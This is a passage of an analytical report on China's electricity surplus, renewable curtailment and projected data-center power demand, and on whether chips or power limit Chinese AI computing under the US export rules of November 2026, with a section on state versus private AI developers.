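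A fairer comparison with the United States would count China's coal and gas plants at their full rating, as American reserve margins generally do. China's margin would then be about 34%, which is more than twice Fishman's figure for American grids, but not six times as high.

Goldman's 400 GW looks plausible as a national total. In the year to June 2026, China added about 400 GW of generating capacity, but only 110 GW of that was hydro, gas, coal and other plants that can support the grid at peak. At 85% reliability, those plants add about 94 GW of firm capacity. The record load rose by 49 GW, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, so the margin between the two grew by about 45 GW. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the margin to roughly 480 GW in 2030. If the peak rose by 90 GW a year instead, which the NEA thought possible for 2026 in a long heat wave, the margin would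 be only about 320 GW.

### Where and when the margin shrinks

The full national margin is usable only if dispatchers can move power to wherever it runs short. 陆 (2026), in *7月以来全国用电负荷两度刷新历史纪录，电力保供两手抓*, reported that for summer 2026 the NEA expected tight supply at peak hours in some eastern, central and southern provinces, a balance in the north and northeast, and a surplus only in the northwest. Transfers between provinces could cover nearly all of the shortfalls.

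Those transfers reached 278 GW in July, and in August Beijing ran partly on solar power from Qinghai at midday and wind power from Heilongjiang in the evening. But storms can cut the lines that carry this power. Liu said typhoons had affected major power plants and transmission between regions shortly before the July heat.

The regional pattern is a problem for some East Data West Computing clusters. Liu named Guangdong, Anhui, Henan, Sichuan and Chongqing as places with special plans for periods when power is tight, and four of the program's ten clusters (Shaoguan, Wuhu, Tianfu and Chongqing) are there. Zhongwei and Qingyang are better placed because the northwest has a surplus. A planner would have good reason to put a large AI project in one of those two clusters if the project could tolerate the distance and get a connection.

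A province can have plenty of electricity over a year and still run short in the month when it needs power most. Sichuan is an extreme case. It was one of five provinces with net electricity exports above 100 TWh in 2025 (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026, *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*), but it depends on hydropower. In August 2022, drought cut its hydropower output by about half, and officials closed factories for more than a week.

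A wider drought would reduce the national margin too. If hydro, nuclear and biomass plants could supply only 50% of their rated capacity, the firm total would fall by 116 GW and the margin would shrink to less than 190 GW. In June, Myllyvirta (2026) warned in *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026* that a forecast "super El Niño" could limit hydropower later in the year, with fuel supplies already tight because of the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

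Dispatchers can offset part of such a loss by reducing demand. Wang Yanzhao of the China Electricity Council said they can adjust more than 90 GW of load, about 6% of the peak, 陆 reported. Planned growth in storage should also help. Dialogue Earth reports a target of 300 GW by 2030.

Coal plants are the largest reserve of energy, as distinct from peak capacity. They ran for only 1,998 hours in the first half of 2026, according to Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks power plants. That is 46% of the hours available. The operating fleet is about 1,245 GW, and the NEA expects computing to use 630 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. To supply all of it, each coal plant would need to run for an extra

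630,000 GWh ÷ 1,245 GW ≈ 506 hours a year,

an increase of about an eighth. Fishman called using idle coal plants "not preferable" but doable, and this calculation supports him.

Running the plants more would require more coal at a price they could afford, which was the problem in 2021. It would also set back China's climate policy just as coal's share of generation has fallen below half, to 49.1% by September 2026. Neither obstacle would stop a government determined to power an AI project, which would need only a small part of the 630 TWh. China therefore has enough fuel and generating equipment for more computing at most hours, but computing is more constrained by supply on hot evenings in provinces that are already importing power.

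### How much wind and solar power goes to waste

Curtailed power seems the easiest part of the surplus to use, because the wind and solar plants already exist. The NEA put curtailment in the first half of 2026 at 8.6% of solar output and 9.1% of wind output, according to Howe and Varadhan of Reuters. Both rates are within the 10% that Beijing has allowed energy-rich regions since 2024, when it raised the limit from 5%.

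Curtailment rates vary widely across western China. In the official data for the first half of 2025, Tibet curtailed 30.2% of its wind output and 33.9% of its solar output, according to Power Technology. Qinghai curtailed 15.2% of its solar output. Xinjiang was also above the 10% limit, as The Japan Times (2025) reported, but Ningxia uses more than 96% of its wind and solar output each year, according to Xinhua's economic information service. Tibet has a tiny share of China's wind and solar plants, so the figure of more than 30% that some writers give for western China is a poor guide to the region as a whole.

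The rate was once this high in Gansu, a much more important province, which wasted nearly half of its wind power for six months in 2016. More recent provincial comparisons are harder to make because the NEA stopped publishing monthly curtailment data by province in March 2026.

Outside researchers think the official figures miss most of the waste. Global Energy Monitor and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) estimate that China lost 26.1% of its potential wind and solar output in the first half of 2026, up from 19.7% a year earlier. CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run* puts the loss at 360 TWh. On the same basis, the plants generated about 1,020 TWh, and the official rates would imply a loss of only about 100 TWh.

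Part of the difference comes from how curtailment is defined. Myllyvirta explains that the official count includes only curtailment for "system reasons" and leaves out some losses that result from market trading or the terms of a plant's grid connection. He estimates the missing amount by comparing plants' actual output with their expected output in the same weather. In the first quarter of 2026, the average wind farm's output fell from 27% of capacity to 22%, and weather explained only about half of the drop.

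This method probably overstates curtailment somewhat, because it counts any shortfall in output that the weather model cannot explain. Some of that shortfall could come from new wind farms that are not yet running properly, poorer sites and dirty solar panels. The official figure is still almost certainly too low. In January and February, output per unit of capacity fell even though wind and sunshine were both better than a year earlier.

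If the researchers' estimate is right, the 30% claim may hold for more of the west. oEnergetice's *Renewable curtailment* reports that 46% of the increase occurred in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Ningxia, Qinghai and Gansu. With a national average of 26%, some of these regions could well be above 30%. This is an inference from a disputed estimate, not an official rate.

Sources also disagree about what causes curtailment. Global Energy Monitor (2026) blames both transmission bottlenecks and market rules that leave too little flexibility. Myllyvirta puts most of the blame on how China runs its grids and coal plants, and cites a model of the 2023 power system in which flexible operation eliminated nearly all curtailment.

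The contract rules support his view. Beijing still expects coal generators to sign annual contracts for 60% to 70% of the electricity they delivered the year before. A coal plant with such a contract has little reason to reduce output when the wind picks up. Most electricity trade between provinces is also arranged a year in advance. Since 2021, wind and solar have supplied only about a fifth of the power on the ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines out of the west, and coal has supplied much of the rest.

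Beijing's own rules, which it wrote to keep coal plants in business, prevent the grid from using electricity that already exists. This complicates the claim that Beijing can direct power wherever it wants. Changing the rules would increase the usable surplus without any new power plants. But an analyst told Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 23 July 2026* (2026) that a revision Beijing proposed that month might "entrench" the inflexibility.

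An AI company could not run a data center on curtailed power alone, because most curtailment happens during sunny or windy hours when demand is low. Yicai Global reports that afternoon prices in Shandong and Sichuan have sometimes fallen below zero. A center that ran only when power was free might leave its expensive chips idle for three-quarters of the year. Curtailed power can make a western center's electricity cheaper, but it adds little to the firm margin.

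### How much power computing will need

If computing grows from 170 TWh in 2025 to the 800 TWh that the NEA expects in 2030, the average increase is

(800 − 170) ÷ 5 = 126 TWh a year.

National consumption rose by about 630 TWh in 2024 and 510 TWh in 2025, so computing's 126 TWh would be a fifth to a quarter of growth at that pace. The China Electricity Council expects slower growth of 4% to 4.5% in 2026, or roughly 440 TWh, and 126 TWh would be almost 30% of that.

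At a constant growth rate of 36%, computing would add only about 60 TWh in 2026, well below the average, but more than 210 TWh in 2030. Planners therefore have a few years to prepare, although building large substations can take most of that time.

Computing's average load would rise by 72 GW, from about 19 GW to 91 GW. Even with some allowance for peaks, this increase is well below the national firm margin. But it would be a serious problem if most of the new load were in Guangdong and the Yangtze River Delta, where many AI companies want to build.

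Other estimates differ widely, both about the future and about what data centers already use:

| Organization | Recent use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency (IEA) | 100 TWh in 2024 | About 200 TWh in 2027 |
| China's telecom research academy | 150 TWh in 2023 | About 400 TWh in 2030, middle scenario |
| Goldman Sachs, early 2025 | 200 TWh | Almost 600 TWh in 2030 |
| Wood Mackenzie | About 200 TWh | 774 TWh in 2030 |
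| NEA | 170 TWh in 2025 | 800 TWh in 2030 |

Ye collected the IEA and Goldman figures in 2025. The forecast by Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, is more recent.

The figures differ partly because the organizations count different things. China's electricity statistics have a category for internet data services, which covers companies that sell data services. Electricity used by a bank's own servers would normally be counted under banking. China Daily reported that the internet data services category used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 44% from a year earlier. At that rate of growth, it cannot have used much more than 80 TWh in 2025, less than half of the NEA's total for computing.

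Assumptions about how hard the servers work matter as much. The telecom academy's 8.1 million standard racks had a combined rating of about 20 GW at the end of 2023. At the national average PUE of 1.48, its 150 TWh implies that the equipment drew 57% of that rating. If the true share was 40%, the total would be

20.25 GW × 0.40 × 1.48 × 8,760 hours ≈ 105 TWh,

close to the IEA's figure for the following year. The IEA models the stock of servers instead of counting racks, and a moderate difference in assumed load would be enough to explain the gap. With so many Chinese racks empty or half-used, either assumption is defensible.

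The forecasts for 2030 differ mostly because they were made at different times. The academy modeled its scenarios about a year before the NEA published its forecast, and Chinese use of AI models multiplied in between. But newer forecasts are not always higher. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, projected that data centers would use 2% of China's electricity in 2030, according to a February 2026 article in Energy Connects. The NEA expects about 6%. If national demand is about 13,300 TWh by then, as the NEA's figures imply, 2% would be around 270 TWh.

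The NEA has more information about planned projects than any outside forecaster, but those plans come from developers who routinely ask for more power than they use. Operators would also need enough chips to consume 800 TWh. The NEA's forecast is best read as the load planners are preparing for, and actual use may well be lower.

### Why China has a surplus

Computing used 1.6% of China's electricity in 2025, so officials are unlikely to have built 543 GW of generating capacity in a single year to supply it. The 440 GW of new wind and solar alone could generate more than 500 TWh a year, three times what all the country's computing centers used.

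Officials approved a wave of coal plants after the power shortages of 2021. They approved most of them because they feared another blackout, and approved the first before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Those plants are now opening. Companies brought 30 GW of coal power into operation in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half since 2016, and have another 274 GW in development.

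Wind and solar grew because Beijing wanted to cut emissions, rely less on imported fuel and support its manufacturers. Developers also rushed to finish projects before guaranteed prices ended for new plants in mid-2025. New solar installations have since fallen by 66%, according to Howe and Varadhan, partly because of the pricing change and partly because of curtailment. Developers would have had less reason to slow down if they had been building to meet AI demand.

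Weak demand elsewhere has added to the surplus. Electricity use rose by 3.9% in the first nine months of 2026, while generating capacity grew by 11.2%. The China Electricity Council attributes the third quarter's slowdown partly to mild weather in central and eastern China and to slower growth in energy-intensive industries. Steel and cement output had already been falling with the property market, which freed some of the power now available for AI.

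Fishman attributes the surplus to decades of deliberate overbuilding. The state does tend to build ahead of demand, but it was building for the whole economy, not for computing in particular. The NEA did not mention computing in a national energy plan until June 2026. Xinhua reported that by the end of September, local authorities had approved only 12 green power direct connections for computing facilities, just over a tenth of the national total.

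Planning for AI may account for more of what China builds from now on, since the government has begun to plan computing and power together. Other users will compete for the same electricity. BloombergNEF expects both industry and electric vehicles to add demand faster than AI through 2030, and China already has more than 51 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles, many of which charge in the evening.

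## How far electricity can make up for scarce AI chips

An AI company can use electricity only to run the chips it has, and it can run only as many of them as its site can power. In symbols,

running chips = the smaller of C and P ÷ p,

where C is the number of chips the company has, P is the site's power, and p is the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. The company's computing is then

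running chips × s × u,

where s is the speed of each chip and u is utilization, the share of that speed in use. Extra power adds computing only when P ÷ p is the smaller limit. If the company is short of chips, a second substation changes nothing.

The data center that DeepSeek is building in Ulanqab can serve as an example. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* puts the site at roughly 1 GW, with the first part opening in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode (2026). A projection in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) for a building elsewhere in Inner Mongolia implies that each of these chips needs about 1.8 kilowatts before cooling. With a PUE of 1.2, a 1 GW site could run

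1,000,000 kW ÷ (1.8 kW × 1.2) ≈ 463,000 chips.

The 160,000 chips would draw only about 350 MW, so chip supply is a much tighter limit than electricity. DeepSeek will presumably order more, but TechNode reports that even the first batch depends on how many Huawei can make.

### Which limit binds in China

Huawei's campus at Horinger, inside the Inner Mongolia hub, is a good place to test this more broadly. Huawei makes the chips it uses there, so no operator in China is better placed to fill a building with them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) covers the American site used for comparison, a campus in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The table gives computing speed in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

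| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ascend 910B and 910C | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Computing, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* ranks Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in the world. Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing, because it has 18% of the power and gets about 40% as much computing from each kilowatt.

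Epoch AI makes these estimates largely from satellite images. Its researchers estimate a building's power from its cooling equipment and count the building as running once the fans appear to be turning. They estimate the number of chips by multiplying the buildings' reported capacity by 76%, the reported rack occupancy of the surrounding district. If Huawei's buildings were completely full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, still less than 10% of Colossus 2's total. The occupancy figure also suggests that the district has room for more servers, though some of the empty racks may be in older halls that don't suit AI.

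Colossus 2 was short of power. xAI, SpaceXAI's predecessor, put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to get the site running quickly. Musk's remark that electricity limits AI fairly describes his own situation, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies face the same limit.

National figures give a similar picture. China has about 10% of the AI computing installed worldwide since 2022, including chips it made itself, and the United States has 72%, according to Epoch AI, which combines customs records with estimates of Chinese production. Chinese firms control somewhat more than 10%, because they also rent chips abroad. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research told Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*, that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of their AI computing. If so, their share of the world total is about

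10% ÷ 0.7 ≈ 14%.

Smuggling makes China's total AI computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The official figure of 1.9 million petaflops for early 2026 converts to nearly the same number at 16-bit precision, so that total is probably not far off.

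Chinese production is small in comparison with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also much faster. Converted to H100-equivalents, Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%,

and at the edge of the uncertainty range it is 6%.

The researchers based this estimate on the supply of memory. An AI chip needs memory that can feed it data quickly, and the best kind is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. American export controls have cut China off from foreign HBM suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, 750,000 use a slower type of memory, 430,000 use foreign HBM from an old stockpile or from smugglers, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use HBM made in China. The stockpile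 will probably run out this year, and with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Buyers behave as if chips are scarcer than electricity. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out in China by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Kok and colleagues cite a Maybank analyst who says that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity and that customers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips. Companies would be unlikely to wait for more chips if they lacked the power to run the ones they had.

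The underused computing centers in many provinces do not contradict this, because more electricity would not fix low utilization or chips that few customers want. A fairer objection is that computing is only one ingredient of a good AI model. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares each layer of the AI industry. It rates China as the leader in energy and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors, yet it rates the two sides' AI models as equal. Chinese labs have evidently found ways to do a lot with a seventh of the world's computing or less, including better algorithms and rented American chips, and these have little to do with cheap power.

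### A year of chips and a year of power plants

The power that China's new AI chips need is modest by the standards of its grid. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.2, Huawei's entire production for 2026 would draw

1,500,000 × 1.8 kW × 1.2 ≈ 3.2 GW.

Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80% of the AI computing that Chinese chipmakers produce, so all of them together would need about 4 GW. A generous estimate of supply would add some Nvidia chips. Suppose that China also received 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s, the number now waiting for Beijing's approval, and that all 660,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents had arrived in the same year. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they would add

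1,260,000 × 1.3 kW × 1.2 ≈ 2 GW.

Even this inflated supply of chips would need only 6 GW in total, about 6% of the about 94 GW of firm capacity China added in the year to June 2026. Running all year, the chips would use 53 TWh, roughly a tenth of what the wind and solar plants built in 2025 can generate in a year.

China's existing power surplus could run far more AI chips than Huawei makes in a year. The national margin on a hot, still evening is about 225 GW after reserves. That would power 104 million Ascend chips, which Huawei would need 69 years to make at its 2026 rate.

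The same calculation casts doubt on the forecast that computing will use 800 TWh in 2030. The forecast requires an average increase of 126 TWh a year, more than twice what the generous supply of chips would consume. Ordinary servers will account for some of the difference, but the NEA seems to be counting on a chip supply several times larger than today's to account for the rest.

### Using more chips instead of better ones

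Electricity can still make up for part of China's disadvantage. A company that can't buy fast chips can buy more slow ones, if it has enough power to tolerate their inefficiency. Huawei has built its product line around this idea. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks so that they work almost like one machine, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips in a single rack. The comparison below uses chip specifications from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

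| | CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | NVL72 (B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, 16-bit | 752 teraflops | 2,500 teraflops |
| Speed of the system | 289 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Power of the chips alone | 269 kW | 86 kW |
| Power per petaflop | 0.93 kW | 0.48 kW |
| Chips per petaflop | 1.33 | 0.40 |

Huawei's system is the faster of the two, but it uses more than five times as many chips and three times the power, so each petaflop takes about twice the electricity and 3.3 times as many chips. The gap in electricity per petaflop is wider between Horinger and Colossus 2, at 2.5 times, partly because Horinger also has older 910B chips and because linking so many processors takes a lot of networking equipment.

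Huawei's 2026 chips go further in the same direction. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 has about 800 square millimeters of computing silicon, down from 1,330 in the 910C, probably because a smaller piece of silicon is less likely to contain a defect. This lets Huawei get more working chips from SMIC's production lines, but each 950DT is only half as fast as an H100. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the 950DT needs about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, more than four times the figure for Colossus 2.

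This inefficiency is affordable. Compared with Colossus 2, the extra power with a PUE of 1.2 is

(3.6 − 0.85) kW × 1.2 = 3.3 kW per H100-equivalent.

At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the wasted electricity costs about 11,600 yuan ($1,700) a year. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT, or $40,000 for the two that match an H100, so over five years the wasted electricity adds roughly a fifth to the price of the chips. That extra cost is tolerable for a company that can't buy Nvidia's best products, and some provinces reduce it further by halving power bills for users of Chinese chips.

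The number of chips is much harder to make up. To match Colossus 2 at Horinger's present efficiency, Huawei would need

1,112,000 × 2.1 kW × 1.2 ≈ 2.8 GW.

A site as efficient as Colossus 2 would need 1.1 GW for the same work. Chinese planners could supply the additional 1.7 GW this campus needs if they had a few years to build substations. But the campus would also take 15 months of Huawei's total output, leaving none for other customers.

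Using large numbers of chips also tends to lower utilization. In Huawei's coming system of 8,192 chips, data between distant chips will pass through several layers of shared links. Software has to keep most of the traffic local, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese labs now have a strong incentive to help Huawei improve its software, so the software gap may shrink faster than the hardware gap.

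Using electricity to make up for scarce chips suits inference better than training. When a model writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory, so memory speed can matter more than calculation speed. Nvidia's B300 calculates almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit precision, but its memory is only twice as fast, and the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. DeepSeek intends to use its 160,000 chips for inference and has no plans to train on them. Cheap power may therefore help China more with serving AI models to many users than with training the most advanced ones, which would be the purpose of a frontier state AI project.

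### What cheap electricity is worth

Alibaba Cloud's Wang Chaoyang estimates in China Policy that a 1 GW center can save 5 billion yuan a year in a low-price region. Electricity there would have to be 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour cheaper to save that much. With western power at 0.4 yuan, a coastal center would have to pay almost 1 yuan, but large users on the coast more commonly pay about 0.6 to 0.8 yuan, so the usual gap is 0.2 to 0.4 yuan.

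Wang's figure is possible if the gigawatt refers to computing equipment alone, since cooling then adds to the consumption. Suppose the coastal center just meets the PUE limit of 1.25 and pays 0.8 yuan, while the western one meets the hubs' limit of 1.2 and pays 0.35. The yearly bills are

coast: 8.76 TWh × 1.25 × 0.80 yuan ≈ 8.8 billion yuan

west: 8.76 TWh × 1.2 × 0.35 yuan ≈ 3.7 billion yuan,

a difference of 5.1 billion. With less favorable prices of 0.6 and 0.4 yuan, the saving falls to 2.4 billion.

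The chips cost much more. One gigawatt of computing equipment would hold about 556,000 of the 950DTs. At $20,000 each they would cost $11 billion, or 75 billion yuan, and a company that replaced them after five years would spend 15 billion yuan a year on chips. Buildings, networks and the rest of the servers are extra. Epoch AI puts the full cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate a 1 GW campus would cost 51 billion yuan a year over five years. This is probably too high for a Chinese site. The estimates for Colossus 2 and the VNET campus in Ulanqab come to almost the same amount per megawatt, which suggests that they use a standard cost that does not reflect the lower price of Huawei's chips.

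The saving on electricity thus equals 16% to 34% of the yearly cost of the chips, or 5% to 10% of the high estimate for the whole campus. That is substantial, but 5 billion yuan is only a tenth of Alibaba's capital spending between July and September, which *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) puts at 50.5 billion yuan. The money would buy another 37,000 chips a year, a 7% addition to the campus, if Huawei had them to sell.

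Delays in getting a grid connection can easily cancel the savings from cheap power. If a company's chips cost 15 billion yuan a year and sit in storage for four months waiting for a connection, the company loses 5 billion yuan worth of use, as much as cheap power would save it in a year. A state AI project would gain more from a substation that was ready on time than from a low electricity price.

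### The American restrictions of November 2026

Until November, Chinese companies could work around the chip shortage without using Chinese electricity by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. According to Kok and colleagues, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had projected that this rented computing would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

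A new American rule took effect on November 19. In announcing it, BIS (2026), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, said the aim was to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

- Anyone supplying advanced AI chips to a data center needs a license if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The rule applies worldwide and also covers chips that have already left the United States if their use changes.
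- Data centers that already provide such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license, with an exception for companies based in the United States.
- Factories outside China have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for certain outside designers is exempt from the controls.

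The threshold for "significant" computing is low. The rule measures it by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the limit is 12 million for a data center or a group of linked ones:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

A frontier lab needs tens of thousands of such chips. Operators must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), so it would be harder for a Chinese company to split a large order into many small ones.

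The effects appeared within days. Chan reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might reduce its long-term target for data centers. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian center meant to serve ByteDance. The Maybank analyst expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI to suffer most, because they will have to rent from larger rivals.

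If Chinese firms lost all one million H100-equivalents they rent abroad and replaced them with Huawei chips at home, they would need about 2.5 GW of power at Horinger's efficiency and nearly 14 months of Huawei's production. The rule therefore increases demand for Chinese electricity, but it also widens the margin by which chips are the tighter limit.

Beijing is responsible for part of the chip shortage. A US rule in the Federal Register had allowed licensed sales of H200-class chips to China, up to half the volume sold in the United States. Nvidia obtained some licenses but has since stopped shipping the H200 there. Chinese officials, who want companies to buy domestic chips, have withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so those chips have more than two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for 2026. If Beijing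 put a state AI project ahead of protecting Chinese chipmakers, it could admit the H200s, which would help the project far more than any discount on power.

### What would make power the limit

Power would become the limit if chips arrived faster than grid companies could connect them. A change in American policy is the quickest way this could happen. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, has considered the case of 3 million H200s going to China in 2026, more computing than it expects Chinese factories to produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would draw about

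3,000,000 × 1.3 kW × 1.2 ≈ 4.7 GW.

This is a small amount for the country but equals about 20 campuses of 240 MW. Nvidia could deliver the chips within a year or so, much faster than grid companies can build large substations. Companies with space in parks that already had power would start at once, while the others would wait. Chinese planners' ability to prepare sites early would then be very valuable.

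Growth in Chinese chipmaking would have a slower effect. Investors hope Huawei's monthly output of its latest chips will rise from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). At 300,000 a month, a year's production would need almost 8 GW, which the grid could still supply easily. These hopes look optimistic because Huawei has so little HBM.

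Electricity could matter more by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make chips equal to 12 to 18 million H100s that year if Chinese companies increased their memory production about eighteenfold from the end of 2026, a scenario it considers optimistic. At Horinger's present 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, that single year's output would need 30 to 45 GW, a third to a half of the firm capacity that China has recently been adding each year. Later chips should use less power for the same work, but eastern provinces that run short of electricity on summer evenings still could not take many of them, and access to power and suitable sites would begin to determine who could expand.

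For a single project, power could become the limit much sooner. If Beijing gave a state AI project every chip that Huawei makes in 2026, the project would have about four-fifths of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Putting all those chips on one campus would take 2.7 GW for the computing equipment alone. The largest AI data center by power in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, has 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). China has no site ready for a 2.7 GW load. Planners could divide the chips among several hubs, which would slow training somewhat, or start building the substations years before the chips were available.

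## Whether the state would favor its own AI project over private Chinese labs

As of early December 2026, China has no publicly known state AI project that could fill a 2.7 GW campus. Its best models come from private companies, which compete fiercely, and the government supports many of them. The government also funds its own laboratories, but they are smaller and mostly do research that companies can build on.

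### State laboratories and private developers

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence once came close to being a state frontier project. The science ministry and the Beijing city government backed its founding in 2018. In June 2021 its researchers presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Companies then took the lead in developing frontier models, partly with the same people. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao work, had helped start Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Yang Zhilin, who contributed to Wu Dao, founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

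The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with government backing, trains large models mainly for science. But its researchers built Intern-S1 in 2025 from Qwen3, a model released for anyone to download by Alibaba, a private company that had already paid for the most expensive part of the work.

Another state institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, is trying a different route to human-level AI with Huawei and a local development zone in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes how the project supplements large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. Its backers plan to extend it nationwide. If the approach succeeded, huge clusters of chips and the power to run them might matter less.

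China's three big telecom carriers, all state-owned, train models too. They matter more as landlords, because they rent space and computing to everyone else.

China has far more private AI developers than state ones. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) names 15 Chinese developers, none of them a government laboratory. Companies from other industries keep entering the field. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares three of them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build language models.

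Which company is ahead depends on the task. In tests that Xinhua reported, Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max used 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor on hard reasoning, and the average task cost about 60% less. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, also released in November, can now interpret images and write code for games and mechanical design. ByteDance is strongest in video, with Seedance. Within a year, Xiaomi's MiMo models were processing nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, although low prices influence what customers choose there.

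The most relevant result for a state project may have come from a private company, the food delivery firm Meituan. Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and that the model was among OpenRouter's top three by the end of June 2026. DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips, so LongCat is good evidence that a Chinese developer can now train a competitive model without Nvidia.

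| Developer | Ownership | Model or model family | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Private | Qwen4-Max | Owns large data centers |
| ByteDance | Private | Doubao; Seedance for video | Rents most of its buildings |
| DeepSeek | Private, with some state investors | V4-Pro | Building its own site in Ulanqab |
| Moonshot AI | Private | Kimi | Rents, increasingly from larger rivals |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State | Intern-S1 | Publicly funded clusters |
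| China Telecom | State | TeleChat | Owns data centers nationwide |

Owning computing power has become more important since the American rule of November 2026 restricted renting it abroad. Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were in the best position because they had invested early in data centers and hardware at home. A state AI project would therefore need chips that a few large private companies hold, or new ones that those companies also want.

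### Whom the hubs serve

At the Zhongwei cluster in Ningxia, state-owned companies supply much of the infrastructure and private companies do much of the computing. Xinhua reported in August that Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Meituan and ByteDance base data operations there, as does the state-owned carrier China Mobile. The cluster has ten large data center parks. Its computers train or run 13 large AI models and serve more than 4,900 companies, including Xiaomi and the social network Xiaohongshu.

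A private company that rents servers from China Mobile in Zhongwei may be using a state-owned building and power from the state-owned generator Datang. It benefits somewhat from state planning without belonging to a state project. The program clearly works largely as shared infrastructure, though the list of tenants doesn't show how much capacity each one uses.

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the country's approach as "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism". Both terms fit Zhongwei, because the government influences where companies compute and what power they use but leaves them to compete over models.

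National policy also favors spreading AI over concentrating it. According to Xinhua, the NDRC said on November 3 that it would use practical applications to drive innovation in 2026-2030, starting with areas such as mining, work at heights and disaster relief. Officials who want AI in mines, factories and hospitals need many suppliers and a lot of inference more than they need one enormous training run.

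### State money in DeepSeek

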